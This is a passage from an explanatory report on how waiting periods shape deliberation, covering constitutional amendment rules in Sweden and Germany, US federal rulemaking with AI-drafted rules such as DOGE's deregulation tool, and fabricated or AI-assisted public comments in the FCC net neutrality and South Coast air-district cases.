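| Dismissal of parliamentary ombudsmen | June 2023 | 4 November 2026 | About 3 years 5 months |
| Holocaust denial | May 2024 | 4 November 2026 | About 2 years 6 months |
| Amendment rule and courts | 1 October 2025 | 4 November 2026 | 13 months |
| Abortion, citizenship and associations | 20 May 2026 | 11 November 2026 | Under 6 months |

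A government can thus shorten the wait by holding the first vote just before an election, but the proposal must normally reach the Riksdag at least nine months before that election. Five sixths of the constitutional committee can waive this requirement.

At the second vote, members can reject an amendment but not improve it, because both votes must be on the same text. The 2026 package made abortion a constitutional right, but it also allowed laws to strip some dual citizens of their Swedish citizenship. The Riksdag's *KU säger ja till grundlagsändringar om abort, medborgarskap och föreningsfrihet* (2026) reports that the Left and Green parties thought the citizenship provision went too far. By then, the Riksdag could not keep the abortion right and drop the rest. Sponsors can therefore protect an unpopular provision by combining it with a popular one before the first vote.

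### Germany changes its debt rules after an election

Germany's constitution requires a two-thirds majority in both chambers for amendments, but no waiting period. This allowed the outgoing Bundestag, the lower chamber, to amend the constitution in March 2025 after voters had elected its successor.

The election took place on 23 February. By 4 March the conservative CDU/CSU, led by Friedrich Merz, and the Social Democrats had agreed to loosen the "debt brake", the constitutional limit on government borrowing. The amendment exempted defence spending above 1% of GDP and created a 500-billion-euro fund for infrastructure and climate investments, according to Clean Energy Wire. The two parties needed votes from the Greens and reached a deal with them on 14 March. On 18 March the outgoing Bundestag passed the amendment by 513 votes to 207, with 489 needed. Oppenhoff's *Bundestag adopts historic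 fiscal package* (2025) gives 512 votes in favour. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, approved the amendment on 21 March, and the new Bundestag met on 25 March.

Supporters gave serious reasons for the spending. Michigan Public's *German lawmakers approve huge defense and infrastructure spending* (2025) cites growing doubts about the strength of the transatlantic alliance and the poor state of Germany's infrastructure. But the reason the vote could not wait another week was that the three parties behind the deal would fall short of two thirds in the new Bundestag. They would have 413 of its 630 seats, 7 too few, according to provisional results in an order by Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2025). They would then have needed votes from the Left, which opposed the extra military spending, or from the far-right AfD.

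The plan became public nine days after the election, so voters had no chance to object to it when they voted. Merz had also campaigned on keeping the debt brake. But the members who voted on the amendment still held office lawfully, and the parties that supported it had won a large majority of seats in both parliaments.

Several opponents went to court before the vote. The AfD and the Left argued that the old Bundestag should not amend the constitution, or even meet, once voters had chosen a new one. The court rejected these cases as clearly unfounded, as Noerr's *Federal Constitutional Court dismisses summary motions against resolution by 20th Bundestag* (2025) explains. The old Bundestag keeps all its powers until the new one meets, so the country always has a working parliament. The new Bundestag could have met earlier, but its parties had not agreed to do so.

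Joana Cotar, an independent member, argued instead that members had too little time to study the amendment. The court considered that wrongly stopping the vote would permanently deny the old Bundestag its chance to vote, while wrongly allowing it would permanently deny Cotar the chance to deliberate properly. Since both harms were irreversible, the court did not intervene. Noerr expected that the court might never decide the main case, because Cotar was leaving the Bundestag. On 20 March the Bundesverfassungsgericht also refused to stop the vote in the Bundesrat.

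Cotar had relied on a 2023 decision in which the court temporarily stopped a vote on a heating law because members might not have had enough time to consider it. In July 2026 the court dismissed the main claim in that case too (n-tv, *Verfassungsklage wegen Beratungszeit für Heizungsgesetz gescheitert*, 2026). Melcher and Krefting report in *Heizungsgesetz-Urteil* (2026) that the court set no concrete limits on the speed of legislation. Members who think a bill is moving too fast therefore cannot cite a minimum number of days.

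Finland's urgent procedure would not have been available for the German amendment, because only 71% of the votes supported it, short of the required five sixths. Under Sweden's old rule, the CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats could have completed the amendment without the Greens, because they had 328 of the 630 seats in the new Bundestag. Under Sweden's new rule, they would have needed support from the Left or the AfD. An election between votes guarantees that a new parliament decides, but the number of parties that have to agree depends on the threshold for the second vote.

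### Whether the formal rules matter

In *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (1994), the political scientist Donald Lutz tried to measure how hard constitutions are to amend. He used the experience of US states to estimate the difficulty added by each step, such as a larger majority, a second vote or a referendum, then added up these estimates to give each country a score. Countries with higher scores tended to amend their constitutions less often, and those with longer constitutions more often. The method assumes that a step adds about as much difficulty in Norway as in Ohio, but a second vote matters much more where control of parliament often changes.

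In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg and the political scientist James Melton questioned whether such scores predict much. They argued that countries have different "amendment cultures", or shared attitudes about whether amending a constitution is desirable, whatever the change. They measured this by how often a country had amended its previous constitution, and found that this rate predicted later amendments better than the formal rules did. However, that rate may also reflect other lasting differences between countries, such as the number of parties or the willingness of courts to reinterpret the constitution.

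In Sweden, custom was stricter than the rules. Each vote needed only a simple majority, but Ruotsi explains that governments did not pursue amendments opposed by either the Social Democrats or the Moderates, historically the two largest parties. Requiring an election did not make amendments rare. Before the 2026 election, seven packages were waiting for a second vote.

Tsebelis replied in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (2022). He used veto player theory to build a new measure of how hard a constitution is to amend, and found that this difficulty does affect how often democracies make significant amendments. Strict rules limit the number of amendments, but the number varies widely under flexible rules because a country that can easily amend its constitution may still not want to. Testing only for a steady decline in amendments as rules get stricter could miss this pattern.

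Both accounts could be right, because custom can restrain politicians even when formal rules are weak. But custom offers less protection against a party that does not share it, whereas Sweden's new threshold will still apply if a future government ignores the tradition of broad agreement. This research counts amendments, so it cannot show whether an intervening election improves them.

### Ways around a hard amendment rule

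When an amendment is too difficult to pass, courts may reach a similar result by reinterpreting the existing text. The US Equal Rights Amendment, which would have banned sex discrimination by government, passed Congress in 1972, but too few states approved it by the 1982 deadline. By then, the Supreme Court had begun to strike down many discriminatory laws under a constitutional clause from 1868.

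Governments can also reinterpret a constitution instead of amending it. Japan has never amended its 1947 constitution, which requires any amendment to win two thirds of both chambers and a referendum. In 2014 the cabinet decided that the existing text allowed Japan to help defend an ally under attack in some circumstances, and the next year parliament passed ordinary laws to permit this. AI can help a government search for such readings and draft the accompanying laws, but it does not shorten the wait for an election, so stricter amendment rules may make reinterpretation more attractive.

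Courts can close some of the loopholes that let governments avoid amending the constitution. Before Germany amended its debt brake, an earlier government used an ordinary budget law to move 60 billion euros of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. The constitutional court struck down the law in November 2023.

A government with enough votes can also replace the whole constitution. Hungary's constitution once required four fifths of parliament to approve the procedure for writing a new one. In 2010 the ruling party, Fidesz, and its allies won two thirds of the seats, which was enough to amend the constitution, and they used that majority to remove the requirement. They introduced a new constitution on 14 March 2011 and adopted it on 18 April, without an election or referendum in between. Spain guards against such quick replacement by requiring a two-thirds vote in both chambers, an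 immediate election, another two-thirds vote in each new chamber and a referendum.

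## Notice-and-comment rulemaking and AI-drafted rules

US federal agencies issue about 3,000 final rules in a typical year. No legislator has to vote for these rules, and the president can direct most of the agencies that write them. Because so few actors can veto a rule, most of the deliberation time has to come from the procedure itself. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the basic steps, and presidents, judges and later Congresses have added to them.

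### The steps and who sets their length

Agency staff start by drafting the rule and a preamble that explains it. For the most expensive rules, they also estimate costs and benefits. Some agencies have extra duties. According to Silver's *AI for Federal Rulemaking*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau must hear from a panel of small businesses before it proposes a rule with significant economic effects on them. Silver worked at the bureau for more than 12 years and helped write about a dozen proposed or final rules.

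If a rule is significant, the agency first sends the draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that shares it with other agencies and can send it back. A 1993 executive order gives OIRA up to 90 days to review it and allows extensions. The agency then publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites comments. The 1946 Act sets no length for the comment period. Agencies usually allow 30 to 60 days, and the 1993 order recommends at least 60 in most cases.

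After the comment period, staff decide what to change. The Act requires only a "concise general statement" of a final rule's basis and purpose, but courts have held that agencies must also answer significant comments, roughly those that would justify changing the rule if correct. The final rule must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, so an agency that changes too much has to ask for comments again. OIRA also reviews the final draft.

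A final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 days if it is major. The 30-day wait does not apply to rules that relieve a restriction, so an agency can often lift a minor safety requirement sooner than it could impose one. But repealing a rule still requires another round of notice and comment, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* notes.

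People whom the rule harms can then sue. A judge can strike the rule down as "arbitrary and capricious" if, for example, the agency ignored an important part of the problem. The rule usually stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it, so the review happens after the fact.

| Step | Usual time | What sets the time |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and analysis | Months to years | The work required |
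| White House review, before the proposal and again before the final rule | Up to 90 days each, or longer with extensions | Executive order |
| Comment period | 30 to 60 days | Mostly agency practice |
| Answering comments and writing the final rule | Months to years | The work required |
| Wait before the rule takes effect | 30 days, or 60 for major rules | Statute |
| Deadline for suing | Usually six years, but 60 days for many air pollution rules | Statute |

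The general statutes fix the length of only one stage of rulemaking, the final wait before a rule takes effect. A president can shorten White House review by changing an executive order, and agencies can shorten most comment periods, although courts sometimes reject very short ones. Drafting a rule and answering comments take months or years, but these stages last only as long as the work does, and AI can shorten them the most.

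### Whose comments change rules

Agencies change rules after reading comments, though usually not by much. Golden's *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998) followed 11 rules at three agencies and found that only one changed a great deal. Susan Webb Yackee's *Sweet-Talking the Fourth Branch* (2006) compared the proposed and final versions of 40 rules with what commenters had asked for. It found that agencies often moved in the direction commenters wanted, especially when the commenters agreed with each other.

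Businesses seem to benefit most from the comment process. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments. Agencies tended to change rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction other groups wanted. Golden had found no clear favoritism towards business, but her sample was smaller. Businesses also write more of the comments. In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) found that industry submitted about four fifths of the comments on 90 rules about toxic air pollution. Industry also had far more contact with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) than public interest groups did before the agency published its proposals.

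These studies cannot show whether the changes were improvements. A company that objects to a deadline may know it is impossible to meet, or may only want to save money, and the agency could make the same change in either case. The studies also miss some of the influence of comments, because an agency that expects a strong objection may deal with it before publishing anything. The logical outgrowth requirement gives agencies another reason to do this, since an agency that leaves large questions open in its proposal risks having to start again. E. Donald Elliott, a former EPA general counsel, compared notice and comment to Kabuki theater, a stylized display of something that really happens elsewhere.

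### Whether procedure has made rulemaking too slow

In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992), the legal scholar Thomas McGarity argued that rulemaking had become rigid, or "ossified", because of a growing list of requirements: demanding court review, White House oversight and compulsory analyses. Agencies that feared losing in court wrote ever longer justifications. They also avoided rulemaking by issuing informal guidance, which involves less public participation, or by leaving outdated rules in place.

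The Yackees tested this thesis in two papers. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) found that procedural requirements did not seem to stop agencies from issuing many rules fairly quickly. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) examined the Department of the Interior's rules from 1950 to 1990, which covers the decades before and after most of the new requirements appeared, and found weak and mixed evidence that rulemaking had slowed or shrunk.

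Richard Pierce, another legal scholar, replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) that most of the Interior rules were too minor for the demanding procedures to matter much. A large sample of routine rules can hide serious delays in a few important ones. Measuring speed also misses any rule that an agency was deterred from starting.

Both sides could be right about different rules, which would fit the wide range of estimates for how long a rule takes. If so, AI would save the most time on large, contested rules, where time for objections also matters most.

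### Three years to change one number

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) gives an example of slow rulemaking. The EPA took three years to change one number, the annual limit on fine particles in the air. It received 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble.

The rule lowered the limit from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic meter. The limit determines which areas states have to clean up. EPA estimated that the new limit would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032, so finishing the rule a year sooner could have saved many lives.

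The public comment period caused little of the delay. EPA announced in June 2021 that it would reconsider the limit and published the final rule in March 2024, 33 months later. Comments were open for two of those months. EPA spent about 11 months updating its scientific assessment with newer studies, and another 11 passed between the end of the comment period and the final rule. AI could help with both stages, but the assessment depends on evidence about people's health gathered over many years, and drafting faster would not produce that evidence.

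The court challenge then took another 27 months. According to Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, the second Trump administration first said it would write a replacement rule, but in November 2025 it instead asked the court to cancel the existing one. If the court had agreed, a single motion would have undone three years of rulemaking without public comment. The judges refused in June 2026 and upheld the limit. They also rejected EPA's argument that it should have reviewed all the science on particles before changing one limit, reasoning that such extra work "could delay but not improve" a revision.

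The same court had refused a similar request about drinking-water limits in January, according to MG+M The Law Firm's *DC Panel Puts the Brakes on EPA's Attempt to Undo PFAS MCLs*. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) describes a wider effort to limit public comment. So slow procedure can protect a rule after delaying it, as long as courts make the next administration follow the same steps. But officials must also carry out the rule. In April 2026, states and environmental groups sued EPA for failing to identify the areas that exceed the new limit.

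### The Transportation Department's plan

The US Department of Transportation's plan to speed up rulemaking with Gemini began with a demonstration to more than 100 employees in December 2025. ProPublica reports that the presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations. Gemini then produced something that looked like a proposed rule on a topic from the audience. But one employee said the document seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the part people would have to obey.

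The presenter described most of what goes into preambles as "word salad". Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues in January that the department did not need perfect or even very good rules. "We want good enough," he said, adding that they were "flooding the zone". That standard could be dangerous, because the department writes rules to keep aircraft in the air and stop gas pipelines from exploding.

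It is unclear how far the plan has spread. By January the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which it had not yet published. Zerzan said his department was leading a wider federal effort, but four senior technology officials told ProPublica they knew of no such plan elsewhere.

### DOGE's tool for deleting regulations

In a 2025 presentation, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) proposed using AI to analyze about 200,000 regulations and estimated that about 100,000 of them could be eliminated, according to *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*, The Jackpot's repost of a Washington Post report. Slides and instructions for staff at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), collected in *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), show how the tool was meant to work.

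The model compares each section of a regulation with the statute behind it and recommends keeping the section or deleting all or part of it. Staff review the recommendations in a spreadsheet. The tool then drafts the proposal, groups the public comments by argument and drafts the final rule. Agency lawyers edit the documents.

Staff make the final decisions, but the process favors deletion, which the instructions call "the default case". A reviewer has to write three or four sentences to keep a section that the model flagged as unnecessary, but only one to delete a section it did not flag. The criteria for deletion include not only legality but also whether a rule's costs appear to outweigh its benefits, which is a policy judgment.

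The slides assume that lawyers currently spend 30 hours on each section: ten drafting the proposal, ten analyzing and answering more than 100,000 comments, and ten writing the final rule. The tool would cut this to 1.2 hours, including 12 minutes for the comments. But even ten hours for the comments is implausible, because it allows only about a third of a second for each. If a proposal covered 20 sections and took 20 times as long, a lawyer would still have only about seven seconds per comment.

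Silver compares the slides' total of 36 hours, which includes policy staff time, with the work that went into a single rule on how mortgage companies pay their loan officers. Seven lawyers and economists worked on that rule nearly full-time for over a year, or more than 10,000 hours. A smaller team could repeal the rule but would still face hard questions. For example, the underlying statute is stricter than the rule and would apply automatically if the rule disappeared.

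According to the presentation, HUD used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections in under two weeks, or more than 100 per working day. Three employees confirmed to the Post that an AI tool had reviewed at least hundreds of lines of regulation. It is not known whether any of this changed the law. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* cites a person familiar with the documents who said that neither the documents nor the Federal Register can be used to determine this.

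### Shorter White House review

In October 2025 the White House budget office, which includes OIRA, also shortened its own review. Its memo cites the "ossification" of rulemaking as a reason, according to The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025). OIRA would now normally review a deregulatory action based on a factual record within 28 days, or within 14 days if the agency considers the old rule plainly unlawful. Regulation Writers quotes an exception for technically complex reviews or those likely to lead to major lawsuits.

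The memo also encourages agencies to repeal supposedly unlawful rules without notice and comment. National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* (2025) points out that the shorter deadlines leave OIRA less time to revise drafts and outsiders less time to ask for changes. The memo lacks the force of law, but agencies are likely to follow it.

These targets apply only to rules that deregulate. McGarity complained that procedure made all rules harder to write, including those that protect people. Speeding up only repeals makes existing protections easier to remove without making new ones easier to create.

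### What faster drafting does not shorten

Suppose a rule takes 900 days from first draft to legal effect. Suppose also that AI cuts the work of drafting and handling comments by 90%, as DOGE promised, and that OIRA meets its 28-day target.

| Step | Days without AI | With AI drafting | With AI drafting and 28-day reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting and analysis | 360 | 36 | 36 |
| First White House review | 90 | 90 | 28 |
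| Comment period | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Answering comments and writing the final rule | 270 | 27 | 27 |
| Second White House review | 90 | 90 | 28 |
| Wait before the rule takes effect | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 900 | 333 | 209 |

The public has the same 60 days to comment in all three cases. Those 60 days grow from 7% of the process to 29%, so an agency in a hurry has more reason to shorten or skip the comment period. The time for officials to consider the comments falls from nine months to less than one. The agency could also publish several proposals at once, and organized campaigns could use AI to send far more comments on each.

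Some of the drafting time will be hard to cut by 90%. Silver expects that AI won't be able to replace negotiations between an agency's offices or the agency's conversations with the people it regulates. These discussions can reveal problems that nobody has written down. For example, a team might draft a trucking rule in 20 minutes, then spend a month learning from drivers that they have nowhere to park for the rest breaks the rule requires.

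Careful checking also takes time. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* argues that an agency should use no more AI text than its staff can properly review. It also advises against using AI for tasks where checking the answer takes as much work as finding it. A lawyer can quickly check whether a rule is consistent with one court decision, but not whether it is consistent with every relevant decision. Summaries of thousands of comments may be just as hard to check, because the only sure way to know that the model missed nothing is to read every comment. An agency could instead test the model on comments from past rules and check a sample of its new summaries.

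### Reasons written after the decision

Courts require agencies to give reasons partly because having to write them can improve the decision. As the law professor Bridget Dooling puts it, "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write" when they try to justify their first conclusion on paper, find they can't, and change their minds. An agency lawyer who spends three weeks failing to explain why a safety requirement is unnecessary may likewise advise keeping it.

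A language model can usually write a plausible argument for whatever its user has already decided. Some models resist when the argument is plainly wrong, but many regulatory questions have defensible arguments on both sides. An official could decide to drop a requirement, then ask a model for a 50-page justification and a reply to each of 400 objections. The published rule would answer every significant comment, but if the official never considered changing the decision, the comments could not have affected it.

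Even before AI, agency staff wrote justifications for decisions that political appointees had already made. But writing them took months, which limited how often an agency could do this and gave staff time to find problems and warn their superiors. If AI writes the justification in an afternoon, a weak rule takes little more work to defend than a strong one.

Better models would make fewer factual errors, the danger that critics of the Transportation Department's plan mention most. But they would not stop an agency from offering an excuse in place of its real reason for a decision, and they could make the excuse harder for a court to detect by writing it well.

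The law forbids an agency to approach a rule with an "unalterably closed mind", but a violation is hard to prove. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, thinks there are reasonable but untested arguments that officials break the law if they merely approve or proofread what a model writes. On this view, officials must check for themselves that the reasoning is complete and reliable, which could take as much human judgment as writing an ordinary rule.

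### The case for AI-assisted rulemaking

Agencies should use AI in rulemaking if it can remove clerical work without removing thought. Silver helped write a 2017 rule on payday loans that drew more than 1.4 million comments, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau needed many contractors to process them. If AI sorted and summarized the comments, the staff who write the rule could spend more time on the arguments.

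AI could also make agencies consider more objections. Before publishing a proposal, staff could ask a model for the strongest case against it, including from groups that rarely comment. This would be especially useful because so many comments come from business. A small charity could use the same tools to understand a 200-page preamble and write a technical response within 60 days. Caputo argues that AI could help courts, Congress and the public examine the assumptions behind a rule, and proposes legal changes to support this.

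There is also a reasonable case for using AI to find bad rules. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* describes great potential in using AI to search existing regulations for duplication and conflicts with statutes. But the foundation, which favors deregulation, warns that a court could reject a final rule over even a small error, because agencies can usually defend a rule only with the reasons they published.

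These benefits depend on when officials use AI. They can improve a rule by using a model to critique the draft while they are still undecided, but using it later to defend their choice mainly saves them work.

### Results by late 2026

As of early December 2026, no agency seems to have publicly identified a final rule as AI-drafted, and no court seems to have overturned a rule because AI drafted it. But agencies may have used AI without disclosing it. Their use of AI to handle comments is more visible. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether commenters support a proposal, and that the Transportation Department uses it to categorize comments.

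The closest court decision concerns grants rather than rules. In 2025 two DOGE employees gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of humanities grants and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher 2026) describes how they adopted its answers as grounds for ending more than 1,400 grants. The government argued that the exchange had only provided context. In May 2026 a federal court ruled that ChatGPT's reasons counted as the government's own and that the cancellations were unconstitutional.

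The judge could see how the government had reached its decision because its questions to ChatGPT had come out in the lawsuit. The government had openly asked for the forbidden criterion. A more careful official could ask for a neutral justification, and a court that saw only the published reasons might never learn what had prompted them.

Courts have also blocked hurried policies with no reported link to AI. A judge threw out a tax notice restricting credits for wind and solar projects because the administration had not properly explained the change or considered people who relied on the old policy, according to Law360's *DC Judge Undoes IRS Wind, Solar Tax Credit Limitations*. AI could have drafted a fuller explanation in minutes. If judges check only whether an agency gave reasons, agencies that use AI will lose fewer of these cases, whether or not they think harder about their decisions.

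The administration is also trying to limit judges' power to cancel rules they find unlawful. It has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges can cancel a rule for everyone, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*. If they cannot, a successful lawsuit might protect only the people who brought it, and the agency could keep applying the rule to everyone else. Opponents would then have to bring many more cases against an agency that could write new rules faster than before.

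## Mass and fabricated public comments

AI can speed up public comments on a proposed rule as well as the rulemaking itself. A campaign that once sent thousands of copies of one letter can now word each copy differently. It can also sign people's names to the letters without their permission.

### Four kinds of comment

In a genuine mass campaign, an organization writes a letter and its supporters choose to send it. Other people use AI to write their own comments, perhaps because they struggle with English or have no time to study a 200-page preamble. Both groups are real people who agree with what they send. Fabricated comments are filed under the names of real people who never agreed to them, or of people who don't exist.

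| Kind of comment | Does the person exist? | Did they agree to it? | Main harm to deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine mass campaign | Yes | Yes | Takes staff time if the agency reads every copy |
| Written with AI by a real person | Yes | Yes | Takes staff time if there are many, each worded differently |
| Real name used without consent | Yes | No | False impression of public opinion, and staff time |
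| Invented commenter | No | No | False impression of public opinion, and staff time |

AI can help with all four, but none of them requires it.

A comment submitted under a false name can still make a correct argument. If an invented engineer correctly points out that a valve fails in cold weather, the agency should still fix the rule. But some comments are useful only if their author is real. A nurse's statement that her clinic cannot meet a deadline is evidence about the clinic only if the nurse exists.

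### Weighing arguments instead of counting them

The Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Marcum and Paine (2026), former federal officials who read and answered public comments, explain in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Act focuses on the substance of each distinct argument. Under this approach, 100,000 copies of a letter make one argument, and fake copies should not affect the decision.

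Copied comments can still waste an agency's time. If 20,000 comments arrive and each takes two minutes to read, one person needs about four months to read them. If 19,900 of them are the same letter, software can group the copies and the reading takes an afternoon. But if AI has worded every letter differently, simple software can't group them. The agency learns nothing more than it would from one letter, and tired staff may skim past the one comment that identifies a real flaw.

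Weighing comments by substance also leaves agencies vulnerable to being overwhelmed with arguments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a California bill, describes a British service called Objector, which uses AI to search planning applications for grounds to object, rank them by impact, and write letters and speeches. A couple in Kent designed it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours opposing one application. The service helps residents who cannot afford a planning consultant, but a company could use similar software to produce 500 technical objections to one federal rule. The agency would have to study each objection to decide whether it needed an answer, and a court could strike down the rule because the agency missed one. An opponent who wants delay may therefore be more successful submitting 500 plausible arguments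 under its own name than a million copies of one comment under false names.

Elected officials have more reason to care about numbers, because they want to know what voters think. Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who wrote the California bill, argues that commenting used to take some effort, which showed that people cared. In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, he asks how a mayor or senator can know what matters to the public once AI reduces that effort to zero. Comment counts never measured overall opinion well, because commenters are self-selected, but they gave some indication of how strongly some people felt.

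Some scholars want agencies to pay more attention to these numbers too. One of them, in an essay for the Center for Progressive Reform, cites the more than 4 million comments on a 2014 climate rule as a sign that people want to take part in government. However, the more weight agencies give to numbers, the more a campaign gains by faking comments.

### How many comments agencies receive

Marcum and Paine counted the comments that agencies published on regulations.gov, the main federal website for rulemaking. The yearly average rose from about 46,000 in 2000 to 2007 to 279,000 in 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million in 2016 to 2025, a 33-fold increase. The growth came from a small number of dockets (the online files that hold a rule's documents and comments) that attracted huge responses. Such dockets became more common over time, although agencies did not open more dockets overall.

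AI cannot explain most of this growth, because much of it came before modern chatbots. The early figures are less reliable because the site opened in 2003 and agencies moved to it gradually. The data also leave out unpublished comments and agencies with their own systems, such as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

Until recently, the Regulations.gov counter of comments received was unreliable. Marcum and Haddad (2026) explain in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that it included unchecked figures supplied by commenters. Reporters wrote that a proposed rule on federal grants had drawn 500,000 comments. The counter showed 496,606, but the agency had posted only 164,654. For a maintenance order covering a single aircraft model, the counter showed 656,575 comments received, but only four were posted. The General Services Administration, which runs the site,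 removed the source of the error on 4 September 2026 but has not corrected the old counts.

The Environmental Protection Agency often posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones, so a gap between the numbers of comments received and posted does not prove that anyone inflated the count. Its proposed rule on which waters federal law protects, whose comment period closed after the correction, is listed with 121,798 comments received and 2,095 posted. In a random sample of 300 proposed rules from before the correction, most of the counts matched closely.

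### The net neutrality docket

The largest known case of fabricated comments predates modern chatbots. In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its rules on net neutrality, the principle that broadband providers should treat all online content equally. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general, Letitia James, found that about 18 million were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

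Law & Crime reported that about 8.5 million of the fake comments used real people's names and personal information without their consent. These came from a campaign that the broadband industry funded to support repealing net neutrality rules. Another 7.7 million came from one 19-year-old college student, according to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*. The student opposed repeal and used software to submit comments from invented people. Only about 4 million comments in the docket were genuine.

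The broadband companies had hired marketing firms to find supporters. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports that investigators found no evidence that the companies directly knew of the fraud, though they had ignored warning signs. Three of the marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million. That is about 50 cents for each of the 8.5 million comments, which would not deter a client with a large financial interest in a rule.

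The investigation also came too late to affect the decision. The day before the FCC voted, 18 attorneys general asked it to wait until investigators had examined the fake comments, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *18 Attorneys General Cite Huge Amount of Fake Comments*. The FCC repealed the rules anyway in December 2017, and James published her findings in May 2021, almost three and a half years later.

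The fake comments probably did not change the result, because the FCC's majority had favored repeal from the start. Specific arguments had more effect in court. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld most of the repeal but ordered the FCC to reconsider parts of it. One reason was that the commission had not properly addressed comments about public safety, including some from a California county whose firefighters depended on broadband.

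### The South Coast vote

A more recent case involves the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent almost two years on rules to shift sales of furnaces and water heaters from gas to electric models, partly through fees on gas appliances. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. In June 2025 its board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

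Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 comments against the rules through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for political campaigns. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that most items before the board attract only a handful of comments. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the campaign. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility, but he did not tell the newspaper who paid for the campaign.

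Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that district staff contacted 172 people whose names appeared on the comments to check whether the comments were genuine. Only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a comment, and three knew nothing about the one sent in their name.

Fewer than 2% of the 172 comments would be fake if everyone who did not reply had sent one, and almost 99% if none of them had, so the survey does not show that 60% were fake. People who find a forged letter in their name may also be more likely to reply than people who remember sending one. A useful survey would need far more replies. If 160 out of 200 randomly chosen people replied and 40 denied sending a comment, between 20% and 40% of the comments in the sample would be fake.

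Other evidence looks suspicious. Several messages that appeared to be from different people came from the same CiviClick email address. One thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Neither fact proves that the letters were sent without the named people's consent, since a platform can send letters for people who ask it to, but both suggest that nobody read the letters carefully before sending them.

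Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, denies that the company used AI in this campaign, although it offers clients AI tools to personalize messages. He had earlier said that it contacted more than half a million people in the region. Even if he is right, the people named on the letters may not have agreed to send them, and their consent matters more than whether the company used AI.

It is also unclear how much the comments affected the vote. People inside the district told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said in a sponsored article, where he had a reason to exaggerate, that the platform "made the ultimate difference". The board had other reasons to hesitate. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, many speakers at the meeting worried about costs, and a federal prosecutor had threatened a court challenge to any ban or penalty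 on gas appliances. But the rules would have passed if two of the seven opponents had voted the other way.

In March 2026, 22 California officials asked the state's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate this campaign and a similar one in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club, an environmental group, supported the South Coast rules. In the Bay Area, an industry coalition used another platform, Speak4, to send emails about air pollution rules (Sierra Club, 2026). Takemura reports that ten people named as senders said they had not sent any. No formal investigation of the South Coast campaign had begun by mid-March, and no investigator seems to have published findings since.

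Accounts of the case have become less accurate over time. Associations of California cities and counties wrote to legislators that a consultant had used AI to generate the emails, and that "many" of the people in the district's audit knew nothing about the emails sent in their names. The district had found three such people, and nobody has publicly established that AI wrote the emails.

### California's new laws

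The associations supported Cabaldon's bill, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. Under the law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), an AI system does not count as a person who may comment or request public records. People may still use AI to help them take part if they do so about as often as an ordinary person would. The law also forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a person contacted a government agency.

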